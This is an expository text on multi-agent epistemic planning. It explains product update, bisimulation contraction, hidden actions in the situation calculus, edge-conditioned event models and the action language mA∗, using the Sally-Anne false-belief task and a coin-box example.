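A world is reachable if a chain of arrows, which may belong to different agents, leads to it from the actual world. From $(w_0, f_0)$, Anne's arrow leads back to the same world and Sally's leads to $(w_1, f_1)$, where both agents have only loops. The other two pairs are unreachable. In $(w_0, f_1)$, for example, Anne made the first move but not the second. Anne knows that she made both moves, Sally believes that Anne made neither, and neither of them thinks the other believes that Anne made only one.

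Formulas about beliefs depend only on worlds that the arrows lead to, so a planner can delete unreachable worlds without changing the truth of any formula at the actual world. Each hidden move doubles the number of pairs, so ten moves by Anne would produce 1,024 pairs if the planner deleted none. Only two are ever reachable, one for what Anne knows and one for what Sally believes.

Adding an observer can make a deleted world necessary. If a third person, Bob, had watched the first move and then gone out, he would believe that the marble was in the box. His arrow from the actual world would lead to $(w_0, f_1)$, so the state would need three worlds.

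Sally can act in secret too. Go back to the state after Anne's first move, and suppose that Anne's umbrella is in the hall, written $u$, and that both of them believe it is. On her way out Sally now hides it in a cupboard. The actual event, $g_0$, makes $u$ false. Sally has a loop there, while Anne's arrow leads to $g_1$, "nothing happens". The update again gives four pairs:

| Pair | True there | Anne's arrow leads to | Sally's arrow leads to |
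|---|---|---|---|
| $(w_0, g_0)$ (actual) | $x, \neg u$ | $(w_0, g_1)$ | $(w_1, g_0)$ |
| $(w_0, g_1)$ | $x, u$ | $(w_0, g_1)$ | $(w_1, g_1)$ |
| $(w_1, g_0)$ | $t, \neg u$ | $(w_1, g_1)$ | $(w_1, g_0)$ |
| $(w_1, g_1)$ | $t, u$ | $(w_1, g_1)$ | $(w_1, g_1)$ |

This time all four worlds are reachable. Anne's arrow from the actual world leads to one where only she acted, and Sally's leads to one where only Sally acted. From either of these, the other agent's arrow leads to the world where nothing happened. Each agent is right about the location of the object she moved and wrong about the other. Anne believes that Sally believes the marble is in the basket and the umbrella in the hall, $B_A B_S(t \land u)$, but Sally holds only the belief about the marble. Sally attributes the same two beliefs to Anne, who holds only the one about the umbrella.

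There are never more than four reachable worlds, however many more secret moves Anne and Sally make. If $n$ agents each act unseen by all the others, starting from a single world, at most $n + 2$ worlds are reachable: the actual world, one for each agent in which only that agent's acts took place, and one in which nothing happened.

States grow faster when the agents start out unsure or suspect something. In the three-children example, eight of the twelve worlds are reachable. Baltag and colleagues also consider a version in which C only pretends to be asleep and suspects the others are whispering, while they believe she is asleep. The event model then needs four events, and one update turns seven worlds into 24, of which 16 are reachable.

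### Merging worlds that no formula tells apart

Two reachable worlds may still be duplicates. Suppose Anne's second move returns the marble from the box to the basket instead of taking it to the drawer. The pairs and arrows are the same as in the table for the drawer, but the marble is in the basket in both reachable worlds. In each world, Anne and Sally believe that it is in the basket, believe that the other believes so, and so on. The same formulas about the marble and anyone's beliefs are therefore true in both worlds.

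The test for such duplicates is bisimulation. Two worlds are bisimilar if they can be matched under these conditions:

- The same facts are true in both.
- For every arrow from the first world there is an arrow of the same agent from the second, and the worlds they lead to also match.
- The same holds for every arrow from the second world.

To find the matching worlds in a finite state, a program can first group worlds with the same facts. If an agent's arrows from two worlds in a group lead to different sets of groups, the program separates those worlds. It repeats this until no group needs splitting. Merging each remaining group into a single world gives the bisimulation contraction of the state.

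After Anne puts the marble back, both reachable worlds start in the same group and all their arrows stay inside it, so they merge into a single world with loops for both agents. This is the state from before the first move, so it contains no trace of what Anne did. Sally's belief is now true only by luck, but the state does not distinguish it from the belief she had while she was looking at the marble. If the secret itself matters, the modeller has to add a fact such as "Anne has moved the marble", which would be true in the actual world and false in the world Sally believes in, so the two worlds would not merge.

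In Bolander's example, a father does not know which of two post offices has his daughter's present. After trying both, he has the present either way. Product update still gives two worlds, one for each office where he might have picked it up, but the same facts are now true in both, so contraction reduces them to one.

Baltag and colleagues show that bisimilar states agree on every formula of the logic and remain bisimilar after the same action happens in both. A planner can therefore contract the state by merging worlds after each action without affecting any later step. Bolander considers contraction indispensable in practice, since long sequences of updates otherwise tend to produce very large models.

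Contraction cannot keep every state small. *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)* (Burigana, Felli and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the puzzle of two generals who can win only by attacking together and can communicate only through a messenger whom the enemy may capture. General $a$ has decided to attack at dawn, but general $b$ does not know this, so the state has two worlds. General $a$ sends the messenger, who arrives, but $a$ cannot tell whether he did, and the state now has three worlds. General $b$ sends him back to confirm, he arrives again, and the state has four.

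Two of these four worlds have the same facts, with $a$ meaning to attack and the enemy holding the messenger. But $b$ knows the plan only in the world where the enemy caught the messenger on his way back rather than on his way out. The two worlds are therefore not bisimilar and have to stay separate. Every further confirmation that gets through adds one more world, because "the messenger arrives" is possible only in the actual world, while "the enemy captures him" is possible in all of them.

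A planner could save more space with a weaker test, which Burigana and colleagues call $k$-bisimulation. It compares worlds by following arrows for at most $k$ steps. The two worlds with the captured messenger pass the test for $k = 0$, which compares only facts, and fail it for $k = 1$, which also compares what each general knows about the facts. Worlds that pass agree on all formulas with up to $k$ nested belief operators. But each later action whose precondition concerns beliefs can use up some of that depth, so merging worlds this way requires knowing in advance how much depth the rest of the plan will need.

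## Observers who allow for hidden actions: uncertainty in place of error

In the event model for Anne's transfer, Sally ends up with a false belief because she believes that nothing happened while she was out. Bolander notes that she need not believe this. If Sally knows that Anne wants the marble for herself, she may suspect that Anne has moved it. The Sally-Anne task implicitly leaves out such guesses about intentions, and so does his formalisation. If we include them, Anne can hide the transfer just as well without giving Sally a false belief.

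### A Sally who suspects a move

To model a suspicious Sally, we keep the two events of the transfer and add two arrows, so that from either event Sally's arrows lead to both:

| Event | Precondition | Postcondition | Anne's arrow leads to | Sally's arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e_0$: transfer (actual) | $\top$ | $\neg t \land x$ | $e_0$ | $e_0$ and $e_1$ |
| $e_1$: nothing happens | $\top$ | $\top$ | $e_1$ | $e_0$ and $e_1$ |

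The starting state is the same as for the oblivious Sally, and so are the two worlds after the update: $(v, e_0)$, with the marble in the box, and $(v, e_1)$, with the marble in the basket. Anne has only loops. Sally now has arrows from each world to both, so at the actual world

$$x \land B_A\,x \land \neg B_S\,t \land \neg B_S\,x.$$

Sally believes neither that the marble is in the basket nor that it is in the box, but she is still sure that it is in one of them and that Anne knows which. As in Bolander and Andersen's version of the story, she is unsure but believes nothing false. Anne has failed to make Sally believe $t$, although Sally saw no more of the transfer than before.

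Sally is just as unsure on a day when Anne leaves the marble alone. The actual event is then $e_1$, but the update gives the same worlds and arrows. An oblivious Sally would have been right that day.

If Anne does not realise that Sally is suspicious, the event model needs four events: "transfer" and "nothing" with a suspicious Sally, and "transfer" and "nothing" with the oblivious Sally whom Anne imagines. After the update, Sally is unsure where the marble is, while Anne falsely believes that Sally believes it is in the basket. Sally also believes that Anne has this belief, because Anne has it in both of the worlds Sally considers possible.

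### How many unseen moves?

Every world after an update pairs an old world with one event, so Sally allows for at most one unseen move per update. Suppose Anne needs two moves to get the marble to the attic, the first of them to the stairs. After one update, a suspicious Sally considers the basket and the stairs possible but not the attic, however long she has been out. The modeller can repeat the update, but must decide how many times and must do so even if Anne does nothing. In effect, all the agents know how many updates have happened.

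Models with such a clock are synchronous. In an asynchronous model, agents do not know how many actions have taken place, so they have to allow for any number of hidden ones. *Asynchronous Knowledge with Hidden Actions in the Situation Calculus* (Kelly and Pearce, 2015) shows how a computer can reason about such agents.

The situation calculus is a logical language for action and change that goes back to John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes in the 1960s. A situation is a complete history of the actions performed since some starting point. If $s$ is a history, $do(c, s)$ is the same history with $c$ added at the end, where $c$ is an action or several simultaneous ones. Facts such as "the marble is in the basket" are true or false relative to a history. Actions change facts as they do in product update.

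Histories can also serve as possible worlds. Scherl and Levesque's *Knowledge, action, and the frame problem* (2003) gives the standard account of how an agent's knowledge then changes. After an action $c$, the agent keeps the histories it considered possible in which $c$ could have happened, and adds $c$ to the end of each. If $c$ was the agent's own sensing action, the agent also drops the histories in which the result would have been different.

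When other researchers extended this account to several agents, they kept the assumption that everyone notices every action. This has an absurd result in the Sally-Anne story, where Sally comes to know that the marble is in the box without having seen Anne move it. After Sally goes out, the only history she considers possible ends with her leaving. When Anne moves the marble, Sally adds "Anne moves the marble" to that history.

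### Observations and views

Kelly and Pearce drop the assumption by separating actions from observations. An observation is a notice that an agent receives when an action happens. For every agent, action and history, the modeller specifies the set of observations the agent makes. If the set is empty, the action is completely hidden from that agent. An observation can also be vague, as when an agent hears footsteps without knowing whose they are.

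An agent's view is the sequence of its observations, leaving out the moments when it observed nothing. If Sally puts the marble in the basket and leaves, and Anne then moves it, the history contains three actions. Anne's view has three entries and Sally's has two, and nothing in Sally's view marks where an entry is missing.

In history $s$, agent $i$ considers a history $s'$ possible exactly when

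1. $s'$ is legal, which means that every action in it was possible at the time,
2. $i$ has the same view in $s'$ as in $s$, and
3. $i$ considered the starting point of $s'$ possible at the outset.

The agent knows a fact if it is true in all of these histories. There are infinitely many for Sally. In one, nothing happened after she left. In others, Anne moved the marble once, moved it and put it back, or moved it ten times. The marble is in the basket in some and in the box in others, so Sally does not know where it is.

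Sally stopped knowing when she went out, as in the system of Engesser and colleagues. But Kelly and Pearce model only knowledge, so their Sally has no belief that could be true by luck.

If an agent's initial knowledge is true, everything it knows in this model is true. The actual history is always among those the agent considers possible, because it is legal and produces the agent's view. The agent also never forgets anything, because its view only grows. Kelly and Pearce's Sally is unsure what has happened to the marble since she left, but she still knows that she put it in the basket.

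### Updating what an agent considers possible

The definition compares whole histories, which is impractical for a program that follows a story step by step. Kelly and Pearce therefore give an update axiom with two cases, and prove that it always picks out the same histories as the definition:

- If the agent observes nothing when an action happens, it goes on considering exactly the same histories possible.
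- If the agent does observe something, it takes each history it considered possible and extends it by any action that could have happened there and would have produced exactly the same observations. It then also allows for every continuation by further actions it would not notice.

An agent allows for hidden actions in advance, so it does not need to change its beliefs when one takes place. An agent that has not yet observed anything also allows for hidden actions.

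An earlier axiom by Yves Lespérance and colleagues lacked this feature. It allowed for hidden actions before the agent's own latest action but not after it. Just after putting the marble in the basket, Sally knew it was there. If Anne then did something in secret, even something as irrelevant as opening a window, Sally's set of possible histories grew and she no longer knew the marble was there, although she could not have noticed Anne's action.

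Kelly and Pearce illustrate their axiom with *Hunt the Wumpus*, a textbook exercise in which hunters look for a monster in a dungeon. Their dungeon has nine rooms in three rows of three, numbered 1 to 9, with passages between neighbouring rooms. The Wumpus sits in room 5, in the middle, and never moves. It causes a stench in the rooms next to it, and its scream when shot is audible everywhere. The two hunters, Bob and Ann (not the Anne of the marble), start in room 1, where they know there is neither Wumpus nor stench. They see each other's actions when they are in the same room, and hear each other from adjacent rooms. The hunt has four steps:

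1. Bob moves to room 2 and smells the stench. Ann sees him go, so she knows where he is. She keeps this knowledge while she stays in room 1, because she would hear his footsteps if he left.
2. Bob raises the alarm. Ann hears it from an adjacent room, and since she knows where Bob is, she works out that room 2 has a stench.
3. Ann moves to room 4 and smells the stench there too. Only rooms 1 and 5 are adjacent to both 2 and 4, and the Wumpus is not in room 1. She now knows that it is in room 5.
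4. Ann shoots into room 5, hears the scream and knows that the Wumpus is dead.

In the third step Ann finds the Wumpus but loses track of Bob. She is now in room 4, which is not adjacent to room 2, so Bob could move from room 2 to room 3 without her hearing him, and then on to rooms 6, 9 and 8. She would hear him enter rooms 1, 5 or 7, so she can rule those out. Bob has stayed in room 2, but Ann no longer knows where he is because she walked away.

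Both cases of the axiom apply here. When Ann enters room 4, she observes her own move and the stench. She discards the histories in which room 4 has no stench and adds every history in which Bob then moves away unheard. If Bob now actually goes to room 3, she observes nothing, and the set of histories she considers possible stays the same because it already includes this one.

After the shot, Ann also knows that Bob knows the Wumpus is dead, even though she doesn't know where he is. In principle, he could have seen the shot and heard the scream, seen a shot that missed, or only heard the scream. She knows that the Wumpus was in room 5 and that Bob was not with her in room 4, so he must have only heard the scream.

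When agents share information quietly, the others may not notice. *Resolving Asynchronous Distributed Knowledge* (Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and Lerouvillois, 2026) describes such a case, retold here with the marble. Anne knows that the marble is not in the basket, and Bill knows that if it is not in the basket, it is in the box. Cath knows what each of them knows. Anne and Bill then pool their knowledge, so both know that the marble is in the box. If Cath notices, she knows that they both know. If she may have missed it, she still considers it possible that Anne does not know where the marble is. If Anne next pools her knowledge with Cath, Bill in turn does not know that Cath has learned anything.

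### Knowing what one's own action achieved

Scherl and Levesque proved that agents in their account know the effects of their own actions. Kelly and Pearce explain that this cannot hold in general once there are hidden actions, because an agent may make something true and others may undo it without the agent noticing.

Suppose Sally drops the marble through a hatch into a basket in the next room, where Anne may be, and Sally cannot see through the hatch. She knows that she dropped the marble and no longer has it. But things would look the same to her if Anne had taken the marble out a moment later. Sally therefore does not know that the marble is in the basket, even in the first instant, when it is still there.

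This is stricter than everyday usage, but it follows from two assumptions. What an agent knows depends only on its initial knowledge and its view, and whatever it knows is true. If Sally knew in the first instant that the marble was in the basket, she would still know it after Anne took it out, because her view would be the same, and so she would know something false. To let Sally be sure of what she has just done, a modeller has to drop one of the assumptions. In a model of belief, what an agent believes need not be true, so Sally can remain sure and be mistaken.

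An observation can go out of date just as quickly. If Sally checks the basket with a camera while Anne is reaching into it, the picture may already be wrong when Sally sees it.

Kelly and Pearce also prove that their account coincides with the older one if all agents notice every action. In that case, agents again know the effects of their own actions, because nobody can undo them in secret.

### The persistence condition

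A program cannot check infinitely many histories to find out whether Ann knows where Bob is. The usual way to avoid this in the situation calculus is regression, in which the program repeatedly rewrites a question about the situation after an action as a question about the situation before it, until only the initial situation is left. Hidden actions interfere with regression because any number of them may have followed the last action the agent noticed.

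Kelly and Pearce solve this with the persistence condition, a formula that is true for a fact $\varphi$ and an agent $i$ exactly when $\varphi$ holds now and would still hold after any sequence of actions that $i$ would not notice. They paraphrase it as "if φ were to become false, I would notice". The formula describes only the present situation, so the program can apply regression to it like any other formula.

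The program builds the formula in rounds. It starts with $P^0 = \varphi$, and in each round it adds the requirement that no single hidden action can break the formula of the previous round:

$$P^{n+1} = P^n \land \forall c\,\big(c \text{ is possible and } i \text{ would not notice it} \to P^n \text{ holds after } c\big)$$

If $P^n$ already implies $P^{n+1}$, another round would add nothing. The program has then reached a fixpoint, and $P^n$ is the persistence condition.

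For the stench in room 2, the program stops immediately because no action can remove it. For "Bob is in room 2", it finds that Ann would notice him leaving only if she is in room 2 or an adjacent room. No action hidden from Ann can change which room she is in, so the second round adds no new condition. Ann meets the condition when she is in room 1 but not when she is in room 4.

The next example shows why one round may not be enough. Suppose that Sally's basket has a lock and that Anne can take the marble out only with the key. The key is on a hook in the room, in Anne's hand or in Sally's pocket, and Sally notices everything that happens in the room while she is there. For the fact "the marble is in the basket", the rounds give the following:

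| Formula | The marble is in the basket, and ... |
|---|---|
| $P^0$ | (no further condition) |
| $P^1$ | Sally is in the room, or Anne does not have the key |
| $P^2$ | Sally is in the room, or the key is in Sally's pocket |
| $P^3$ | the same as $P^2$ |

$P^1$ does not cover the possibility that Anne takes the key from the hook first and the marble afterwards. $P^2$ does, and the program can stop. If Sally hangs the key on the hook and goes out, she no longer knows that the marble is in the basket, even if Anne never touches the key, but if she goes out with the key in her pocket, she still knows. Unlike the agents of Engesser and colleagues, she can know a fact she is not observing, as long as nobody can change it without her noticing.

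To find out whether an agent knows $\varphi$ after an observation, the program works back one step. The agent knows $\varphi$ if, before the observation, it knew that any possible action producing that observation would make the persistence condition of $\varphi$ true. By repeating this step for each earlier observation, the program reduces the question to what the agent knew at the start. Agents can do the same calculation themselves, because it requires only their own view and not the actual history, which they do not know.

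However, the rounds may never end. Kelly's (2008) doctoral thesis, *Asynchronous Multi-Agent Reasoning in the Situation Calculus*, constructs a case that we can picture as an endless row of lamps, numbered from 0. Somebody can switch a lamp off only if the next one is already off, so lamp 0 is sure to stay on exactly when every lamp is on. But the first round adds only that lamp 1 is on, the second that lamp 2 is on, and so on. After any number of rounds, the formula covers only finitely many lamps, although the condition that every lamp is on is short.

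Each round also involves a proof in first-order logic, and the search for that proof may run forever. Kelly's thesis contains an argument that the persistence condition always exists, even if the program never finds it, but Kelly and Pearce later wrote that the fixpoint may not exist at all. The later statement is safer, because a single formula cannot always sum up infinitely many requirements.

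Kelly and Pearce list three kinds of domain in which the calculation is certain to end:

- Every agent notices something whenever an action happens. No action is then completely hidden, so the persistence condition of a fact is the fact itself.
- There are finitely many objects, agents and actions. Only finitely many different formulas are then possible, so the rounds must reach a fixpoint. The Sally-Anne story belongs here.
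- There are finitely many actions without parameters, and the effects of each are the same whatever the situation, as in the simplest forms of classical planning.

For harder cases, they also suggest an approximation that tracks only whether an agent knows each single fact to be true or false. The program can work out the persistence conditions for these facts once, in advance, but it loses knowledge of the form "one or the other". If Sally knew only that the marble was in the basket or the box, the program would treat her as knowing nothing about where it is.

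### Caution and trust

A cautious observer allows for every hidden action that might have happened, while a trusting one assumes none did. Suppose Anne moves the marble on one day in fifty. A trusting Sally is wrong only on that day. A cautious Sally is never wrong, but she cannot say where her marble is on any of the fifty days.

The two Sallys plan differently. The trusting Sally goes to the basket to fetch her marble, and on one day in fifty her plan fails. The cautious Sally needs a branching plan, in which she looks in the basket first and then, if the marble is not there, in the box. Her plan always works, but she has to make it even on the 49 days when the basket would have been enough. Caution therefore makes sense when a mistake would be serious and checking takes little effort. Checking takes more effort as the number of possible hiding places grows.

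Whether Anne can deceive Sally depends on the choice of model. If Sally is cautious, she never believes anything false, so Anne can make her ignorant but no plan can achieve $x \land B_S\,t$. To predict or create false beliefs, a planner therefore has to model at least some agents as trusting.

The cautious Sally's immunity to error also depends on the modeller, because she allows only for the actions on the modeller's list and relies on the modeller's description of what she would notice. If a magpie can take the marble out of the basket but the modeller has omitted magpies, Sally may "know" that the marble is in a locked room when the magpie has taken it elsewhere. She also loses knowledge needlessly if the list includes actions that nobody would ever perform.

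Kelly and Pearce mention an alternative for models of belief, the trusting approach, in which agents assume that no hidden actions have occurred until they find evidence to the contrary. An agent who discovers a mistake can then infer that something happened unseen. Logicians can also rank possible worlds by plausibility, so that Sally believes the marble is in the basket without ruling out that Anne has moved it.

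Kelly and Pearce suggest another refinement of their model. Instead of allowing for every possible action, agents could allow only for those that others are permitted to perform or have a motive for. This would let the model represent Bolander's Sally, who guesses at Anne's intentions. If Sally thinks that Anne wants the marble, she allows for the move and becomes unsure where the marble is. If she thinks that Anne has no interest in it, she rules the move out and remains confident that the marble is in the basket. If Anne then moves it on a whim, the actual history is no longer among those Sally considers possible, and she has a false belief again.

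## Representing who observes what

The event model for Anne's transfer has Sally's absence built into it. That works in a story where she has just gone out, but a planner applies the same action in many states, including some where Sally is standing next to the basket.

### A transfer that deceives Sally while she watches

In a shortened story from Bolander, Anne moves the marble while Sally is still in the room. The state before the move, which has a single world $v$, and the event model are the same as when Sally is out of the room, so the result is the same too. Sally still believes the marble is in the basket, even though she watched Anne take it out.

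A planner with this action would make the same mistake. For the goal $x \land B_S\,t$, it would return the one-step plan "move the marble", which works only if Sally is out of the room.

The modeller could instead supply two versions of the transfer, one for when Sally is in the room and one for when she is out. But each additional person doubles the number of versions, so if five people might or might not be watching Anne, the planner needs 32 versions of the same transfer.

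### Arrows with conditions

Bolander argues that in most real cases, who observes an action depends on the state and not on the action. He therefore attaches a condition to each arrow in the event model, and the arrow counts only where its condition is true. He calls the result an edge-conditioned event model ("edge" is another word for arrow). If $p$ stands for "Sally is in the room", the transfer looks like this:

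| Event | Anne's arrow leads to | Sally's arrow leads to |
|---|---|---|
| $e_0$: transfer (actual) | $e_0$ | $e_0$ if $p$, $e_1$ if $\neg p$ |
| $e_1$: nothing happens | $e_1$ | $e_1$ |

Only the arrow clause of product update changes. Agent $i$ has an arrow from $(w, e)$ to $(v, f)$ if $i$ has an arrow from $w$ to $v$ and the condition on $i$'s arrow from $e$ to $f$ is true at $w$, the world where the arrow starts. In the short story, $p$ is true at $v$, so Sally has a loop at $(v, e_0)$ and believes that the marble is in the box. If she has gone out, $p$ is false, and she has the same false belief as before.

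### Who sees whom

A fact like "Sally is in the room" works only for the Sally-Anne story. Bolander replaces it with a general one, $\mathit{sees}(i, j)$, which means that agent $i$ observes everything agent $j$ does. Sally may see Anne without Anne seeing Sally. Agents normally see what they do themselves, although the notation allows a "drunk agent" who does not.

Two general actions are then enough for the whole Sally-Anne story:

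- $do(i, \varphi)$: agent $i$ makes $\varphi$ true. Everyone who sees $i$ observes this, and everyone else believes that nothing happened.
- $oc(\varphi)$: an observability change, which alters who sees whom. Only the agents whose own seeing $\varphi$ mentions notice it.

With these actions, the four steps of the story are:

1. Sally puts the marble in the basket: $do(S, t)$.
2. Sally goes out: $oc(\neg\mathit{sees}(S,A) \land \neg\mathit{sees}(A,S))$.
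3. Anne moves the marble: $do(A, \neg t \land x)$.
4. Sally comes back: $oc(\mathit{sees}(S,A) \land \mathit{sees}(A,S))$.

At the end, Sally believes that the marble is in the basket. Without steps 2 and 4, she would believe that it is in the box. Each line translates one sentence of the story almost word for word. Bolander wants this because he aims for a program that can formalise a story from the informal telling alone, without requiring ingenuity.

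The action $do(i, \varphi)$ has two events however many agents there are. Bolander counts $2^{n-1}+1$ events in an ordinary event model that covers the same cases, where $n$ is the number of agents. Each of the $n-1$ agents other than the performer may be watching or not, which makes $2^{n-1}$ possible audiences. An ordinary model needs one event for each audience and one more for "nothing happens". That makes 3 events for Sally and Anne, and 513 for ten agents.

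The choice of who notices an observability change affects what agents believe about each other. Suppose Sally stays in the room but starts to daydream, $oc(\neg\mathit{sees}(S,A))$. Only Sally's seeing has changed, so Anne does not notice, even if she is looking at Sally. If Anne now moves the marble, Sally still believes that it is in the basket, while Anne believes that Sally saw the move, so Anne has deceived Sally without knowing it. Bolander also considers a version in which anyone who sees Sally notices when her attention changes. If Anne were looking at Sally, she would then know that she had deceived her. He defends his simpler choice with the example of a couple in one room, who notice what each other does but not necessarily when the other stops paying attention.

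A group has joint attention when all its members see one another and this is common belief among them. An observability change creates joint attention when it makes every member see every other and they all notice the change. Whatever any member then does becomes common belief in the group.

Two agents can watch each other and still lack a common belief about what happened. Suppose Sally and Anne secretly watch each other through separate keyholes, and each believes that nobody is watching her. If Anne moves the marble to the box, both believe that it is there, but this is not a common belief because Anne believes that Sally missed the move.

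### Three kinds of observer

An agent either sees another agent or does not, but people often see that somebody is doing something without seeing the result. *An Action Language for Multi-Agent Domains* (Baral, Gelfond and colleagues, 2022) presents mA∗, an action language that allows for this. An action language lets a modeller describe actions in short, English-like statements, from which a program computes their effects. In mA∗, three statements describe the transfer: moving the marble causes it to be in the box and not in the basket, Anne observes the move, and Sally observes the move if she is looking.

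The language has three types of action. World-changing actions alter facts, sensing actions tell an agent whether something is true, and announcements pass on information, which in mA∗ is always true. For each action and each state, every agent falls into one of three classes:

| Type of action | Full observer | Partial observer | Oblivious agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-changing | sees the change | (no such class) | believes nothing happened |
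| Sensing | learns the result | learns that the full observers know the result | believes nothing happened |
| Announcement | believes what the speaker says | learns that the full observers know whether it is true | believes nothing happened |

The program uses the statements and the current state to determine each agent's class, then builds the event model. A world-changing action has two events, as in the transfer. A sensing action has three: the agent finds that the fact is true, the agent finds that it is false, and nothing happens. Full observers have a loop at each event. Partial observers also have arrows between the two finding events, because they cannot tell which has occurred. Oblivious agents have arrows from both finding events to "nothing happens". The model for an announcement has the same events and arrows, but the actual event is always the one in which the announcement is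 true.

Baral and colleagues prove that an action does not change the beliefs of oblivious agents, and that full observers who knew those beliefs beforehand still know them afterwards.

Several planners accept problems written in mA∗ or a closely related language, including the planner that Burigana, Fabiano and colleagues (2020) describe in *Modelling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning in ASP*.

### Planning who will be watching

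The main example in mA∗ has three agents, A, B and C, in a room with a locked box that contains a coin. Everyone is looking at the box, only A has the key, and nobody knows which side of the coin is up. A wants to find out. She also wants B to know that she has found out, but she wants to keep this from C. The rules are as follows, where $x$ is the agent who acts and $y$ another agent:

| Action | Possible if | Effect | Full observers | Partial observers |
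|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ distracts $y$ | both are looking at the box | $y$ stops looking | $x$ and $y$ | none |
| $x$ signals $y$ | $x$ is looking and $y$ is not | $y$ starts looking | $x$ and $y$ | none |
| $x$ opens the box | $x$ has the key | the box is open | $x$ and anyone looking | none |
| $x$ peeks | the box is open and $x$ is looking | $x$ learns which side is up | $x$ | anyone else looking |

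A's plan is to distract C, signal B, open the box and peek at the coin. The first two steps only change who will observe the last two.

Suppose that the coin shows heads. The plan then works out like this:

1. A distracts C, who stops looking at the box. B does not notice.
2. A signals B to look. B is looking already, so the signal changes nothing. By the rule in the table, A could not even give it, and she can leave it out. If B had been looking away, he would have missed the next two steps without it.
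3. A opens the box. A and B see this, while C still believes that the box is closed.
4. A peeks. She learns that the coin shows heads, and B, as a partial observer, learns that she now knows which side is up. C believes that nothing has happened.

At the end, the agents believe the following:

- A believes that the coin shows heads, that B knows she has looked, and that C suspects nothing.
- B does not know which side is up, but believes that A does.
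- C does not know either, and wrongly believes that the box is closed and that A is as ignorant as before.

A has achieved all three of her aims. In Baral and colleagues' calculation, each step doubles the number of worlds, from 2 at the start to 32 at the end. If we delete the unreachable worlds and merge the duplicates, 7 remain.

The same description of peeking works no matter who is watching. If A peeks while C is looking away, then signals C and peeks again, C is oblivious the first time and a partial observer the second time. With ordinary event models, the modeller needs a separate model for each occasion.

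The list omits what B believes about C. B did not notice the distraction, so he still believes that C is looking at the box and should conclude that C saw A open it. But under the original mA∗, he believes that C thinks the box is closed. The story of Sally and Anne shows the same fault more clearly.

### Sally at the window

Suppose that Sally goes out and then secretly watches the room through a window while Anne moves the marble from the basket to the box. Where does Anne believe that Sally believes the marble is? The answer is the basket, because Anne does not know that Sally was watching. This is a second-order false-belief task. Sally and Anne are both right about the marble, and the only false belief is Anne's belief about Sally. Bolander works through an equivalent story, in which John watches through a window while Mary moves some chocolate.

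After Sally has gone out, the state has one world, where the marble is in the basket and neither agent sees the other. Sally then starts to watch Anne, which is the action $oc(\mathit{sees}(S,A))$. Only Sally notices this change, so the state now has two worlds. In the actual world, $v_0$, Sally sees Anne. Anne's arrow leads from $v_0$ to $v_1$, where Sally does not see her.

Anne now moves the marble, $do(A, \neg t \land x)$. Three of the four pairs are reachable:

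| World | Marble | Does Sally see Anne? | Anne's arrow leads to | Sally's arrow leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(v_0, e_0)$ (actual) | box | yes | $(v_1, e_0)$ | $(v_0, e_0)$ |
| $(v_1, e_0)$ | box | no | $(v_1, e_0)$ | $(v_1, e_1)$ |
| $(v_1, e_1)$ | basket | no | $(v_1, e_1)$ | $(v_1, e_1)$ |

The condition on Sally's arrows gives different results in different worlds. It is true at $v_0$, so in the actual world she observes the transfer. It is false at $v_1$, so in the world Anne believes in, Sally misses it. The result is

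$$x \land B_S\,x \land B_A\,x \land B_A B_S\,t.$$

The formula $B_A B_S\,t$ also holds at the end of the ordinary story, where Anne is right about Sally. Here Anne is wrong, and Sally knows that Anne has this mistaken belief ($B_S B_A B_S\,t$).

Bolander proves that no ordinary event model with two events can produce this result from the state with $v_0$ and $v_1$. In such a model, Sally's arrows from the transfer would be the same in every world, so she could not observe it in one world and miss it in another. The smallest ordinary model has three events: a transfer that Sally sees, a transfer that she misses, and "nothing happens". Its events and arrows have the same pattern as the final state, so the modeler has to work out the end of the story before drawing it.

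### The same story without worlds

Engesser and colleagues get the same answer from their lists of true and mere beliefs. Anne has beliefs about two facts here: whether Sally's belief about the marble is correct, $\mathit{TBA}_S\,t$, and whether it is a mere belief, $\mathit{MBA}_S\,t$. Her beliefs about these facts can themselves be observations, lucky beliefs or false beliefs:

| After this event | Sally's belief about $t$ | Anne's belief about $\mathit{TBA}_S\,t$ | Anne's belief about $\mathit{MBA}_S\,t$ |
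|---|---|---|---|
| Sally turns away and goes out | lucky | observation | observation |
| Anne loses sight of Sally | lucky | lucky | lucky |
| Sally looks in through the window | observation | lucky | false |
| Anne moves the marble | observation | false | false |

In the last step Sally sees the marble move, so her belief stays correct. Anne expects it to become false, because she saw the marble move and thinks that Sally did not. Engesser and colleagues capture this with a second-order rule, where $\mathit{FBA}$ stands for a false belief about something and $\mathit{OBS}$ for observing it:

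$$\neg\mathit{MBA}_S\,t \land \mathit{FBA}_A\,\mathit{MBA}_S\,t \land \mathit{OBS}_A\,t \;\triangleright\; \mathit{TBA}_A\,\mathit{TBA}_S\,t$$

If Sally and Anne both observe the marble but Anne believes that Sally does not, then moving the marble turns Anne's correct belief about where Sally thinks it is into a false one.

A companion rule covers the case where Sally's belief really does switch between true and false:

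$$\mathit{MBA}_S\,t \land \mathit{MBA}_A\,\mathit{TBA}_S\,t \;\triangleright\; \mathit{TBA}_A\,\mathit{TBA}_S\,t$$

This rule is right if Anne does not see the marble move, because she still thinks Sally is right about where the marble is. As printed, it is too broad. Suppose Sally is out, Anne has lost sight of her, and Anne moves the marble herself. Anne should conclude that Sally is now mistaken, but under the rule she still believes Sally is right. The rule needs an exception for when Anne sees the change and rightly believes that Sally does not. Engesser and colleagues add that the story ends in the same state if Sally looks in only after the move, but this is true only with the exception.

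### Why the original mA∗ failed

*Action Language mA∗ with Higher-Order Action Observability* (Buckingham, Scheutz and colleagues, 2024) applies the original mA∗ to the story of the window, and mA∗ gives the wrong answer, that Anne believes that Sally believes the marble is in the box.

The original version sorts the agents into classes only once, in the actual world. Sally is watching in that world, so she and Anne are both full observers, and the event model gives each of them a loop at the transfer. Product update then applies these arrows in every world, including the one Anne believes to be actual, where Sally is not watching. Every full observer is therefore automatically right about who else is observing.

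The coin-box plan fails for the same reason. C is looking away in the actual world, so C's arrow leads to "nothing happens" in every world, including those where B believes C is looking.

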